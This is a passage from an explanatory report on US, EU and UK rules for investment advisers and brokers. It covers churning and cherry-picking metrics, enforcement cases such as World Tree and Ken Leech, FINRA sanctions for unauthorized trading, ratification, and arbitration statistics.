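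The Department of Labor adopted a rule in 2024 that would have covered many such recommendations. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule that July, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2026. On March 18 the department removed it and restored the five-part test from 1975, according to its release *US Department of Labor restores long-standing investment advice rule* (2026). The department said the 2024 rule had wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they had no relationship of trust with the client, and that it had no current plans for another rule. Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) still described the five-part test as the governing one in July 2026.

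The broker's client still has some protection, because Regulation Best Interest covers the recommendation. If an investment adviser had made the same recommendation, the federal fiduciary duty would apply, because the SEC's interpretation expressly includes advice on moving retirement savings.

### Discretion under EU and UK rules

The main EU law on investment services, MiFID II, treats discretionary management as a separate service from advice. A firm provides "portfolio management" if it has discretion over individual clients' investments under their mandates. If the client must approve each trade, the firm is giving investment advice. UK law also treats managing another person's investments with discretion as a separate regulated activity. In the United States, one adviser registration covers both services.

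A portfolio manager must assess whether the service suits the client before it begins. The manager asks about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk. Later trades must also suit the client. The client should understand the risks of having the portfolio managed this way but, unlike under the *Follansbee* test for brokers, does not need to be able to judge each trade.

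Because the client does not see trades in advance, the EU rules rely heavily on reports. Retail clients normally receive a statement every three months showing the portfolio's contents, value, costs and performance. The manager must also periodically explain how the investments still fit the client's needs. If the portfolio falls by 10 percent from its value at the start of the reporting period, the manager must alert the client, and must do so again at each further 10 percent. Each alert is due by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold.

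If a portfolio starts the quarter at €100,000, the manager must tell the client when it falls to €90,000 and again at €80,000. The manager does not have to sell anything or stop trading. The client can then ask questions, change the mandate or end it. The rule misses slow losses because it measures each quarter's loss from that quarter's starting value. A portfolio that lost 9 percent in each of four quarters would be down 31 percent without an alert, though the quarterly statements would show the decline.

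The UK inherited the 10 percent alert from the EU and later abolished it. The case for abolishing it is reasonable, because in a general market fall thousands of clients receive an alarming message on the same day, and some will sell at the worst moment. But the alert is most useful when one manager loses money in a calm market, because the client would otherwise have no reason to look at the account before the next statement.

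### Whether disclosure is enough

In 1940, leading advisers favored standards stricter than disclosure. Under the professional code in the SEC's study, they were to avoid any affiliation that could bias their advice, accept payment only from clients, and take no share of clients' profits. Some told the SEC that advisers should not trade for themselves in securities that interested their clients. The Supreme Court noted this view in *Capital Gains* but did not have to decide whether the law prohibited such trading, because the SEC had asked only for disclosure.

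Supporters of disclosure can argue that it leaves the choice with the client. Some clients may want an adviser who also runs a good, inexpensive fund, and a ban on that conflict would deprive them of it. The Court also thought disclosure was not onerous for advisers. The asset manager Allianz told the SEC that it had never encountered a conflict it could not fully and fairly disclose.

Allianz has an obvious interest in that answer, and its experience is a poor guide to what an inexperienced client can understand. The Consumer Federation of America supported a stricter draft, which would have barred advisers from relying on consent if they could not disclose the material facts fully and fairly. The SEC replaced that general statement with guidance on specific disclosure and on conflicts too complex to explain.

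The unconscious bias that concerned the Court in 1963 also weakens disclosure. If advisers do not know how much a payment affects their judgment, they cannot tell the client, who has to guess how far to discount the advice. A client who approves each trade can at least be more skeptical when the adviser recommends a fund that pays the firm, but one who has delegated the decision consents once, perhaps by signing an agreement, and finds out about the purchase afterwards.

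Other laws therefore ban some conflicts. With some exemptions, ERISA prohibits a fiduciary from dealing with a plan's assets in the fiduciary's own interest or taking payments from those who do business with the plan. MiFID II prohibits portfolio managers from keeping commissions from fund companies or other third parties, though they may accept minor non-monetary benefits. Such bans probably protect retail clients who have delegated their decisions more reliably than disclosure does, because they do not depend on the client understanding the conflict.

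No ban can remove every conflict, though, because the client has to pay the adviser somehow. An adviser who charges 1 percent of assets a year loses $500 a year if the client withdraws $50,000 to pay off a mortgage, and so has a reason to advise against the withdrawal even when it is right for the client. Disclosure is useful here because the client makes the decision and can ask someone else who has nothing to lose from it.

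## How abuse of trading authority is measured

A broker or adviser can misuse authority that the client gave them. They can trade too much, charge for managing an account they ignore, or keep the best trades and leave clients with the rest. Each order may look proper on its own, so investigators must examine totals and patterns.

### Churning

A client who sues for churning under federal fraud law has to prove three things:

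- **Control.** The broker decided what the account traded, through formal discretion or de facto control.
- **Excess.** The broker traded too much for this client's goals and finances.
- **Scienter.** The broker meant to defraud the client or recklessly disregarded the client's interests.

FINRA's Rule 3260(a) is easier to break. It prohibits trades in a discretionary account that are "excessive in size or frequency" given the account's financial resources and character. Commissions and motive aren't part of the test, so a broker who believed in every trade can still violate the rule. Because the rule covers size as well as frequency, a single very large purchase could violate it.

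Two ratios measure excess:

- Annual turnover = (purchases ÷ average equity) × (12 ÷ number of months)
- Annual cost-to-equity ratio = (commissions, fees and margin interest ÷ average equity) × (12 ÷ number of months)

Equity is the account's value minus what the client has borrowed against it, and analysts usually average the month-end figures. Turnover counts only purchases because, when a broker sells one stock to buy another, counting both trades would count the same money twice.

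Suppose a client's equity averages $100,000 over nine months. The broker buys $450,000 of securities in that period, and the client pays $16,500 in commissions, fees and margin interest. Purchases are 4.5 times equity, or 6.0 times at an annual rate, which means the broker has replaced the whole account every two months on average. Costs are 16.5 percent of equity, or 22 percent at an annual rate, and the investments must earn that much for the client to break even. US shares have returned roughly 10 percent a year over the long run, so even a talented broker would probably lose this client money.

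### The thresholds of 6 and 20 percent

Regulators and arbitrators commonly treat a turnover of 6, or a cost-to-equity ratio above 20 percent, as a sign of excessive trading, though no statute contains either number. The formula for turnover, purchases divided by the average amount the client had invested, dates back to a 1958 SEC decision, *Looper and Company*. In *Mihara v. Dean Witter* (1980), the Ninth Circuit noted that courts and commentators had suggested 6 as a sign of excess, but said there was no clear line. The 20 percent figure became customary through SEC and FINRA disciplinary decisions.

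The cost-to-equity ratio equals turnover multiplied by the cost of each dollar of purchases. In the example, a turnover of 6.0 and a cost of 3.67 cents per dollar give a ratio of 22 percent. The two thresholds therefore coincide only when trading costs about 3.3 cents per dollar, which is expensive. A client who pays a tenth of a cent per dollar could have a turnover of 6 and lose only 0.6 percent of equity a year to costs.

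Turnover can be misleading in other ways. A client who keeps $100,000 in four-week Treasury bills and replaces them as they mature has a turnover of 13 and pays almost nothing. A new client whose broker invests $100,000 of cash in the first month has an annualized turnover of 12, although the broker only did what the client asked. Conversely, a broker who moves a client into a new fund every four months, at a 5 percent sales charge each time, produces a turnover of only 3 and costs of 15 percent. Both ratios are below the thresholds, but the trading would be very hard to justify.

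Two of the older cases also show why the thresholds are only guides. If Sheldon Leib's equity had averaged the full $30,000 he deposited, his turnover would have been about 7.5 and his costs about 25 percent a year. His equity probably averaged less, which would make both ratios higher. He still lost his case, because he controlled the account. Bertha Hecht's costs were only about 7 percent a year, using the midpoint of the account's starting and ending values as her average equity, yet the court found that her broker had churned the account. She was a 77-year-old widow living partly on her savings, so trading could be excessive for her at costs well below the 20 percent threshold.

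### When regulators stopped having to prove control

Until June 30, 2020, the quantitative part of FINRA's suitability rule applied only to brokers with "actual or de facto control" of an account. FINRA proposed deleting those words in 2018. The change took effect the day firms had to start complying with Regulation Best Interest, which also has no control requirement.

| Basis for the case | Control | Intent or recklessness |
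|---|---|---|
| Churning as federal securities fraud | Required, formal or de facto | Required |
| FINRA Rule 3260(a) | The broker or firm must have discretionary power | Not required |
| Regulation Best Interest, or Rule 2111 since June 30, 2020 | Not required, but the broker must have recommended the trades | Not required |

The change matters most for capable clients who approve whatever their broker suggests, because a regulator no longer has to challenge the client's competence.

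Regulators judge whether trading is excessive by the client's own goals and finances, and trades that are solely the client's idea don't count as recommendations. Both points weaken the objection that brokers may now hesitate to help clients who want to trade often. The larger limitation is that Regulation Best Interest did not give clients a new right to sue, so a client who wants compensation under federal fraud law must still prove control and scienter.

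### Reverse churning

A fee based on the account's value removes the usual reason to churn, because the adviser earns no more by trading. But the adviser also collects the fee even when doing nothing. In reverse churning, a client pays such a fee for an account that hardly trades and receives little or no management.

Suppose a client pays an annual fee of 1.2 percent on $100,000, or $1,200, and the account has two trades that year, which would have cost $50 each in commissions. If the adviser does nothing else, the client overpays by $1,100 a year.

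Reverse churning is harder to prove than churning because inactivity is often good advice. A client who holds a few broad funds for retirement should trade very little, so no minimum turnover rate could distinguish neglect from a sound decision not to trade. An adviser who reviews a holding every month and decides to keep it leaves the same trading record as one who forgets that the client owns it. An investigator therefore needs other evidence, such as notes of reviews and meetings, the services the agreement promised, and the reason the client was in a fee-paying account.

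In 2019, the SEC brought a case of this kind against firms in the Raymond James group. It found that they had not consistently done the reviews they promised for advisory accounts, including accounts that had gone at least a year without a trade. The firms paid about $15 million to settle that charge and a separate one about excess commissions. It was much easier for the SEC to check whether the firms had done the reviews than to show that the accounts should have had trades.

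Losses caused by neglect are also difficult to calculate. A client whose adviser neglected the account while an investment fell has to show, without relying on hindsight, that a careful adviser would have sold it, and when. Losses from churning are easier to calculate because the client can at least add up the commissions.

### How cherry-picking works

Advisers often combine several clients' orders into one large order (a block trade) and place it through a shared account at the broker (an omnibus account). They then divide the shares among the clients at the same average price. This is efficient and stops one client from getting a better price just because the adviser placed that client's order first.

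An adviser who waits to divide shares among accounts can keep the winning trades and give clients the losing ones. Suppose the adviser buys 400 shares of Y at $50 in the morning without naming a client. If Y closes at $51, the adviser assigns the shares to their own account and gains $400. If Y closes at $49, the adviser assigns them to a client, who loses $400. Over 50 such trades, half of them winners, the adviser gains $10,000 and the clients lose $10,000, even though the adviser has no skill at picking shares.

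The client can't see this on a statement, because the statement shows a real purchase at the price the adviser paid. It can be seen only by comparing the client's trades with those in other accounts, which the adviser's broker, its custodian or a regulator can do.

Investigators usually measure the first-day return, the change from the purchase price to that day's closing price. This return may differ greatly from what the client eventually earns, but it reflects what the adviser could see when assigning the trade.

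### Calculating the odds

Suppose an adviser's own account receives half of all trades. Investigators examine 50 trades that were already winning when the adviser assigned them and find that 40 went to that account. If the adviser had ignored the results, each winner would have had an even chance of going there. The probability of 40 or more would then be the number of ways to choose 40 or more of the 50 trades, divided by 2^50, which is about 0.000012, or 1 in 84,000.

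The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the adviser's account normally receives half of the trades. If it normally receives 65 percent, the chance is about 1 in 60. The second is that the adviser made 50 separate decisions. If the trades came in ten batches of five, and each batch went entirely to one account, the adviser made only ten decisions. The chance of the adviser's account getting at least eight of the ten batches is about 1 in 18, which is weak evidence of abuse.

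A regulator that screens many firms also has to expect false alarms. More than 16,000 advisers are registered with the SEC, so a test that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest advisers would produce about 16 false alarms.

If correct, the figure of 1 in 84,000 is the probability that an adviser who assigned trades without regard to their performance would get such a lopsided result. It is not the probability that the adviser is innocent. The figure makes luck an unconvincing explanation, but the accounts may have had different strategies that led to different results. Courts therefore spend most of their effort on explanations other than luck.

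### World Tree

World Tree Financial was a small adviser in Lafayette, Louisiana, with 161 clients and about $54 million under management in 2018. Wesley Perkins, its chief investment officer, made all the trades and divided them among the accounts. His co-owner, Priscilla Gilmore, was in charge of compliance.

In its complaint, the SEC (2018) compared first-day returns from March 2011 to September 2015. It used actual returns for shares bought and sold on the same day, and the next morning's opening price for trades around company earnings reports.

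| Accounts | Trades assigned | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Nine accounts of Perkins, Gilmore and their businesses | 1,865 | +2.2% |
| Other clients | 22,220 | +1.0% |
| Two accounts of one client | 2,239 | −1.05% |

The two losing accounts belonged to one client, Matthew LeBlanc, who held one of them through his business. They were the firm's largest accounts, worth up to $20 million, and the SEC alleged that they were large enough to absorb steady losses without him suspecting fraud. They received 48 of the 50 worst trades and a share in only six of the 50 best.

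Two trades from 2014 show the method. At 12:28 p.m. one day in February, Perkins bought 5,000 shares of a social media company at $66.39. The company announced disappointing results at 4:29, and at 5:40 he assigned all the shares to one of LeBlanc's accounts at the original price. The stock opened the next morning at $50.61, a loss of almost $79,000. In July he bought 3,000 shares of the same company shortly before it announced good results. He divided those among about 23 favored accounts, including his own and Gilmore's, and the shares opened 22 percent higher.

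According to the complaint, the favorable trades were worth roughly $350,000 to the owners' accounts and $2.5 million to other clients. The SEC argued that this made World Tree look better at investing than it was, which would help a firm keep its clients.

Charles Schwab, the broker and custodian, noticed the pattern in 2015 and asked how World Tree assigned its trades. Gilmore sent documents full of numbers that Schwab's investigator could not understand. She and Perkins then said they kept no records after assigning the trades. Schwab ended its relationship with World Tree. The firm's manual required it to keep those records. It also required Perkins either to write down each account's shares before placing an order or to divide the shares in proportion to account size, and either method would have prevented the abuse.

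After a trial, the court found in January 2021 that Perkins had cherry-picked trades between July 2012 and July 2015, according to the SEC's *World Tree Financial, LLC, et al*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result in Judge Higginson's opinion in *Securities and Exchange Commission versus World Tree Financial, L.L.C* (2022). Perkins had assigned 90 percent of his trades after the market closed. The SEC's expert, Cathy Niden, estimated that the pattern had less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring if he had ignored first-day returns when assigning trades. She acknowledged that she could not identify which individual trades were improper.

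The defense expert objected that Niden had relied on paper gains and losses and had assumed all clients should earn the same return. Perkins said LeBlanc's accounts received more trades because they had more money. They did receive about 61 percent of the dollars invested, but even if each trade had a 61 percent chance of going to them, the odds of their receiving at least 48 of the 50 worst trades would be only about 1 in 100 million. The accounts' size also makes it harder to explain why they received so few of the best trades.

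Perkins and World Tree argued on appeal that the SEC needed direct evidence. The court disagreed, holding that reliable statistics can prove cherry-picking and that circumstantial evidence can prove scienter. But the trial judge had also heard about the missing records and heard LeBlanc testify that he never agreed to take the losses. The judge had watched Perkins testify, too, and did not believe him. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings based on such evidence, so the decision doesn't establish that a figure of one in a million would be enough alone.

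The court ordered Perkins and World Tree to give up $347,947 plus interest. Niden had calculated that sum by comparing what each group of accounts received with its fair share of the first-day profits. Perkins also paid a $160,000 penalty, the firm $300,000, and Gilmore $80,000 for misleading clients.

### The defense of different strategies

Advisers accused of cherry-picking often say that the accounts followed different strategies. This defense worked in *SEC v. Slocum, Gordon & Co.*, a 2004 federal case in Rhode Island. The judge believed the advisers' explanation that the statistics reflected their trading strategy. An employee who had processed the paperwork on nearly every trade also testified, and the judge concluded that no scheme could have happened without her knowledge.

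Gregory Paris, a Chicago adviser, tried the same defense before trial. He said he day traded for himself but invested for the long term for his clients. Judge Gottschall (2022), in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Paris et al*, let the case continue. She asked why an adviser with a long-term strategy would make day trades for clients, let alone mostly losing ones. She did not decide whether statistics alone would have been enough, because the SEC had also described particular runs of trades. For example, it said Paris bought and sold the same fund on three consecutive trading days in October 2016, kept the gains of $1,545 and $581, and gave the $2,897 loss to a fund he managed for clients.

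During the main period, Paris assigned 1,928 of 1,979 day trades to himself and 51 to clients. The SEC alleged that he kept 49 of the 50 best trades, but he would have received most of those anyway because he took nearly all the trades. The worst trades are stronger evidence of abuse, because 43 of the 50 went to clients. About 67 percent of his own day trades made money, compared with 8 of the clients' 51, or about 16 percent.

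### Ken Leech and Western Asset

Ken Leech was co-chief investment officer of Western Asset Management, a bond manager with about $308 billion at the end of 2023. The SEC (2024) accused him of cherry-picking from January 2021 to October 2023. He typically assigned trades hours after making them, often near or after the end of the trading day. According to the complaint, gains went mainly to Macro Opportunities, a strategy he had started in 2012, and losses to the larger Core and Core Plus strategies. The SEC put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion. Prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case and valued the first-day gains and losses at about $600 million each.

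According to InvestmentNews' *Ken Leech formally charged by SEC, US Attorney's Office* (2024), Leech's lawyer replied that the charges ignored fundamental differences between the strategies, that first-day performance was irrelevant to managing them, and that Leech had gained nothing.

Differences in strategy could explain some of the pattern. A manager might reasonably prefer to wait until a bond's price had fallen before adding it to long-term portfolios, and would then give those portfolios many trades with first-day losses. The SEC answered that the strategies held similar assets and that an investment suitable for one was often suitable for the others. Even a manager with innocent motives would have harmed Core investors by charging them the morning price for bonds they could have bought for less that afternoon.

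First-day performance matters even to a client who holds a bond for years, because a portfolio that receives a bond at $100 when the market price is $99 is $1 worse off than if it had bought at the market price, whatever the price does later. Leech's team circulated a daily performance report for Macro Opportunities, and he called a day's gain a "plus score".

The argument about motive is harder to assess. The SEC alleged that each dollar in Macro Opportunities could earn Western Asset about four times as much in fees as a dollar in the other two strategies. Leech's bonus depended on the firm's profits, and in March 2023 he moved millions of dollars of his own deferred pay into the favored portfolios. In *Storied Bond Trader Ken Leech Makes His Last Trade*, the investment research firm Morningstar was nevertheless unconvinced by the financial motive prosecutors described.

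Morningstar also thought the government might struggle to convince a jury with aggregate statistics. Leech worked by hand and left no electronic record of when he decided where a trade should go, which made it hard for prosecutors to prove their case and for him to prove his innocence. His lawyers complained that the government had no witness or document to establish the scheme's details. In November 2025 they argued in court for a list of the trades prosecutors would use, as Lee (2026) reports in *Leech of Franklin WAMCO Pleads Guilty after Charged with Cherry Picking*.

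On June 12, 2026, after jury selection had begun but before the jury heard the case, Leech pleaded guilty to one count of obstructing an SEC proceeding, and prosecutors agreed to drop the four fraud charges. The obstruction concerned his testimony to the SEC in March 2024. *Former star US bond manager Kenneth Leech pleads guilty* (Stempel, 2026) reports that he answered yes when asked whether he had "an allocation in mind" when placing trades. Cleary Gottlieb (2026), one of the law firms that defended him, puts the agreed sentencing range at six to twelve months in prison, compared with a maximum of 65 years on the original charges.

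The plea weakens Leech's defense but does not prove the fraud. If he had chosen a portfolio before each trade, he could not have based the choice on that day's result, and he has now admitted that his testimony on this point was false. But a manager can choose the portfolio late for reasons other than the day's gain or loss. The SEC also had an easier task against World Tree, because it only had to show that cherry-picking was more likely than not. Prosecutors would have had to prove it against Leech beyond a reasonable doubt.

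On October 6, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked the court to approve a settlement of its case against Leech. Without admitting the allegations, Leech agreed to a $3 million penalty, a ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company, and a forthcoming bar from the industry. *Ken Leech Charge*, a page by the compliance software seller SteelEye, reports that the court entered the judgment that month. Leech was still awaiting sentencing on the obstruction count when the SEC made its request.

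Western Asset had agreed in June to pay $100 million, also without admitting wrongdoing. In mandatory training, the firm told portfolio managers to assign trades at or near the time they made them. The SEC found that the firm knew Leech's practice was different from other managers' and did not take reasonable steps to detect and prevent the misconduct, according to Simpson Thacher's *SEC Watch Monthly Takeaways for Asset Managers June 2026* (2026). If the firm had required Leech to record a portfolio for each trade when he placed it, investigators could have checked his decisions directly instead of inferring them from probabilities.

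## The enforcement record on trading without authority

Churning and cherry-picking are abuses of authority that a broker or adviser already has. A broker can also trade without valid authority, which breaks the rules even if the trade is sensible and cheap. This happens in three ways:

- **The client never agreed to the trade.** A broker who buys $20,000 of X in a non-discretionary account without asking has no actual authority. The purchase violates FINRA's Rule 2010, its general rule on ethical conduct.
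- **The client agreed, but only orally.** A broker whose client has said "trade as you see fit" has permission, but still violates Rule 3260(b) because the client has signed nothing and the firm has not accepted the account as discretionary. FINRA normally treats this as a violation of Rule 2010 too.
- **The client signed a mandate, but the trade is outside its limits.** If the mandate forbids options and the adviser buys some, the adviser has breached both the agreement and an agent's duty to act only within actual authority. An investment adviser may also have breached the federal fiduciary duty, and a broker may have violated Rule 2010.

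A trade the client never allowed can also be fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud. According to a guide for brokers on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, this is because the broker has withheld a material fact from the client. But the rule also requires scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness), so a broker who mixed up two clients' orders would probably not have committed fraud. The guide is less reliable when it lists margin trading as a defense. A margin agreement usually lets the firm sell a client's holdings to cover a debt, but it does not let the broker choose new investments.

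### Ten trades for four sisters

In 2023 Barry Buchholz, a broker in Iowa, met with a longtime client, an 83-year-old widower, and his adult children to discuss the father's investments and estate. The father died that May, and his four daughters each opened a non-discretionary account with Buchholz for their inheritance. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that between September 21 and 28, Buchholz placed 10 trades without asking any of the daughters, putting $590,795 of their money into mutual funds. He earned $16,245.63 in commissions, and the daughters learned of the trades from their account statements.

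One daughter told Buchholz to sell her shares, and he did. Shortly afterwards he sold another daughter's shares, again without asking. Both lost money and recovered it through settlements, including $15,000 from Buchholz. The other two daughters kept their shares and made a profit, but they also complained. FINRA (2026) suspended Buchholz for one month, fined him $7,500 and ordered him to give up the $7,480 in commissions he had earned from the two daughters who made a profit.

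FINRA deferred both payments, which usually means that a broker who has left the industry has to pay only if they try to return. Buchholz settled without admitting or denying the findings, as brokers in these cases usually do, so the evidence was never tested at a hearing. A broker may accept a short suspension because fighting it would cost more. FINRA's account is probably accurate in outline, but it gives only one side.

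### Why oral permission is not enough

*FINRA Suspends Broker for Impermissible Discretionary Trading*, from the regulatory news site FindKnowDo, reports that FINRA suspended another broker for making 165 discretionary trades in 14 accounts over four years. The clients had allowed the broker to make the decisions, but none had given written authorization, and the firm prohibited discretionary trading in accounts of this type.

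The best reason to punish a broker for what can look like a paperwork lapse, even when the clients were content and made money, is that the firm's supervision also depends on the client's signed authorization. A firm that doesn't know an account is discretionary won't approve its discretionary orders or review it accordingly. The broker then has a portfolio manager's freedom but only the supervision meant for someone who follows clients' orders.

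Clients' satisfaction also depends partly on luck. Suppose a broker with only oral permission buys the same fund for 20 clients. Probably nobody complains if the fund rises by 30 percent, but if it falls by 30 percent, several clients may remember giving a narrower permission than the broker remembers. The broker did the same thing in both cases, and punishing only the losing trades would give brokers little reason to get signatures in advance. A signed form also protects an honest broker from a client who denies having agreed.

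These arguments justify requiring the signature, but they don't justify treating trades made with oral permission as harshly as trades made with none. Trading without asking takes control of the account away from the client, which is worse than the loss of some protection when a client agrees only orally.

Paul Snow, a broker in Louisiana, broke the rule while doing roughly what his clients wanted. Eleven clients told him that they wanted to liquidate their fee-based advisory accounts. He wrongly believed that his firm's policies prevented him from making the sales in those accounts, so he converted the accounts to brokerage accounts without telling the clients and sold their holdings there. The sales generated $30,201.52 in commissions that the clients would not otherwise have owed. The firm found out and reversed the transactions, so the clients paid no unnecessary charges and Snow earned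 nothing.

The clients understood that Snow would place trades for them. But he had no written authorization and did not speak to them on the days he sold, so he could not rely on time and price discretion, which normally expires at the end of the day. FINRA (2026) suspended him for six months and fined him $20,000. The penalty also covers his failure to tell clients about the conversions and commissions, which was probably the more serious violation.

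### A limit of "low risk"

Mark Carter, a broker in North Carolina, had oral permission from a married couple to use discretion for "low risk" trading. He traded options without discussing the trades with them. The couple lost more than $600,000, over 99 percent of the value of their accounts. The annualized cost-to-equity ratio averaged 42 percent, about twice the usual warning level. Carter also recorded the trades as the clients' own ideas.

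Carter eventually reported himself to his firm, and the firm repaid the couple after they complained. FINRA suspended him for nine months, fined him $20,000 and ordered him to give up $6,773 in commissions. The commissions were about 1 percent of the loss, so a client who could recover only the broker's earnings would have borne nearly all of it.

Carter had no written authority because the couple had signed nothing, and he also exceeded the oral permission they had given him. FINRA could punish him for trading without written authorization and did not have to decide exactly what "low risk" meant. If the couple had signed a valid mandate with the same words, the meaning of the limit would have been central to the dispute. Almost any reading would exclude trading that destroyed the accounts, but it would be less clear whether the limit allowed a fund of medium-term corporate bonds. A clause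 that banned options would have been much easier to enforce.

Disputes over the limits of valid mandates probably appear in FINRA's disciplinary lists less often than missing signatures do. Long-term mandates are more common with investment advisers, whom FINRA doesn't regulate, and a client whose manager exceeds a limit can treat it as a breach of contract and settle privately. The public record is therefore unreliable evidence of how often managers exceed their mandates.

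### Nearly 10,000 alerts at J.P. Morgan

In April 2026, FINRA fined J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25 million for failing to supervise a broker who had concentrated clients' money in high-yield securities bought with borrowed money. The accounts were non-discretionary, but the broker routinely traded in them without getting permission for each trade.

The firm's surveillance system produced nearly 10,000 alerts on the broker's accounts, including more than 2,500 about overconcentration, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Unauthorized and Unsuitable Leveraged Trading*. Staff often closed them with boilerplate notes that contained nothing specific to the client. Employees also raised concerns internally that the broker might be trading with discretion. AltsWire reports that he said he called clients before placing trades, and that the firm did not verify this. It could easily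 have done so by calling a few clients.

The firm also let the broker weaken the checks that depended on clients. When he objected to the firm sending his clients letters about their account activity, the firm gave in. It allowed him to withhold written notices of margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. It changed dozens of clients' risk tolerances from "moderate" to "aggressive" in its systems without first confirming the change with them. A client who received neither the letters nor the notices could still read account statements, but was less likely to realize how much risk the broker was taking.

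When markets became volatile in March 2020, the clients faced margin calls and had to sell much of their portfolios at steep losses. The firm has since paid more than $55 million to clients who complained and offered about $1.35 million to six others. FINRA's fine came six years after the losses and was about 6 percent of what the firm paid to clients.

FINRA can also punish individual supervisors. In another case settled that month, Frederick Cammarano accepted a $15,000 fine and an 18-month suspension from supervisory roles for failing to act on signs that brokers might be churning clients' accounts.

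### What the Sanction Guidelines recommend

FINRA's Sanction Guidelines recommend a range of penalties for each type of violation. The usual range for exercising discretion without written authority is a fine of $2,500 to $10,000 and a suspension of 10 business days to two months, according to *Exercising Discretion Under FINRA Rules 3260(b) and 2010*, a page by Bakhtiari & Harrison, a law firm that defends brokers. In more serious cases, FINRA can bar the broker from the industry. FINRA revises the guidelines from time to time, so that range may be out of date.

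FINRA recommends harsher sanctions for trades the client never allowed. An earlier revision of its sanction guidelines raised the minimum suspension for unauthorized trades and churning from 10 business days to one month, according to JD Supra. Buchholz was suspended for one month, which seems lenient for $590,795 of trades.

The law firm lists four factors that affect the penalty for using discretion without written authority. The client's express or implied permission counts in the broker's favor. The penalty tends to be higher if the broker's firm banned discretionary trading, if it specifically told the broker not to use discretion, or if the broker went beyond choosing the time and price. According to FINRA's *Sanction Guidelines* page, adjudicators must also weigh any other relevant aggravating and mitigating factors, and can go outside the recommended range.

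Several of these factors applied to one broker. He made about 230 discretionary trades in 34 accounts while under a heightened supervision plan that prohibited him from using discretion. He also stated on firm questionnaires in three consecutive years that he did not use discretion. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Broker for Unauthorized Trading*, he received a three-month suspension and a $10,000 fine. By comparison, Gregory Barr received a 10-day suspension and a $5,000 fine for a single day of such trades.

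James Holmes III, another broker in North Carolina, made at least 250 trades in at least five clients' accounts without written authority and falsely told his firm that he had no unapproved discretionary accounts. FINRA suspended him for eight months and fined him $10,000. It also found that he had recommended very risky options to a client who had told him she could not afford to lose her principal, so the longer suspension covered more than trading without written authority.

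The suspensions usually cost brokers more than the fines. A broker who earns $200,000 a year loses about $50,000 in a three-month suspension, five times the $10,000 fine, and may also lose clients to other brokers in the meantime.

FINRA now sets recommended fines for firms by their size. Financial Planning's *FINRA scraps max fines for various financial violations* reports a recommended minimum of $5,000 for most violations by firms with up to 150 representatives. Firms with 500 or more representatives are in the largest category.

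### Ratification

When a client seeks compensation for an unauthorized trade, the firm may argue ratification, meaning that the client accepted the trade after learning about it. If the client did, the law treats the trade as authorized from the start, and the client can no longer recover the loss by claiming that the trade was unauthorized. FINRA can still discipline the broker, because the broker broke the rules on the day of the trade.

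Suppose a broker buys $20,000 of X on Monday without asking. The client reads the confirmation on Wednesday, understands it and says nothing. X rises to $22,000 over the next month, and the client is pleased to keep it. It then falls to $14,000, and the client demands $6,000 from the broker. If the law allowed this claim, the client could keep any gain and make the broker pay for any loss. The best argument for the defense is that it prevents this.

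Under the Restatement of Agency, a client generally has to know the material facts before ratification binds them. For an unauthorized trade, those facts include what the broker bought, how much it cost and that the client had not authorized it. A client who knows that some of the facts are missing and accepts the trade anyway takes the risk of what they turn out to be. It should also matter whether the client realized they could refuse the trade, because someone who believes they are stuck with a purchase has not really accepted it by keeping quiet.

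The law sets no fixed number of days after which silence becomes acceptance. Silence counts as acceptance when it would lead a reasonable person to think the client consented, so an experienced investor who reads every confirmation has less time to object than one who is in the hospital. Account agreements often try to fix a deadline by stating that a confirmation or statement is final unless the client objects in writing within a set period, such as ten days. A court may still refuse to hold an inexperienced client to such a clause, particularly if the broker persuaded the client not to complain.

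The main criticism of the defense is that it favors brokers over inattentive clients. The broker knows about the unauthorized trade at once, while the client may not open the statement for months. Clients who trust their broker or find statements confusing are easier to exploit and slower to object. A broker can also delay an objection by telling a worried client that the price will recover.

This criticism is strongest where a firm relies only on having mailed a statement. In *Hecht*, the widow's silence counted as acceptance only of what she could understand, which seems a fair compromise. It stops informed clients from waiting to see how a trade turns out before objecting, and it doesn't punish clients who didn't understand the trade. However, it makes the outcome harder to predict, and a client who discovers an unauthorized trade should still object in writing the same day.

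### Claims for unauthorized trading and churning

Clients usually have to bring claims against brokers in FINRA's arbitration system rather than in court. The table shows how many client cases included each type of claim, based on FINRA's *2020 Dispute Resolution Statistics*, later yearly counts and *2025 Dispute Resolution Statistics*.

| Year | Unauthorized trading | Churning |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 362 | 254 |
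| 2018 | 245 | 205 |
| 2020 | 190 | 115 |
| 2022 | 149 | 81 |
| 2023 | 175 | 91 |
| 2025 | 159 | 78 or fewer |

The last churning figure is an upper limit because FINRA lists only the 15 most common types of claim, and churning was no longer among them.

Claims of unauthorized trading fell by 56 percent between 2016 and 2025, while the total number of arbitration cases fell by 29 percent. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* show that unauthorized trading claims then rose to 155 in the first nine months of 2026, from 120 in the same period of 2025.

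The fall in churning claims may partly reflect the shift from commissions to asset-based fees. Lawyers may also be describing the same conduct as a violation of Regulation Best Interest, which also covers excessive trading. Claims under that rule rose from 40 in 2021 to 528 in 2025. One case can include several types of claim, so some of these cases may also have alleged churning.

A claim is an allegation, and most cases end without a ruling on whether it is true. In 2025, 58 percent of all closed cases ended in a settlement, reached directly or through mediation, and arbitrators decided only 20 percent. Clients won damages in 67 of the 240 client cases that arbitrators decided, or 28 percent. These figures cover every kind of dispute, not just unauthorized trading. Firms also have good reason to settle the strongest claims early, so the 28 percent win rate does not show what share of all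 clients had valid claims.

The counts are also hard to turn into a rate, because there is no matching figure for the number of accounts at risk. If 159 claims came from 10 million accounts, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 63,000. If they came from 100 million, it would be about 1 in 630,000. The counts can't show whether a discretionary account is safer than a non-discretionary one either, because most trades in a properly authorized discretionary account are by definition authorized. A client who is unhappy with them has to complain about something else, such as negligence.

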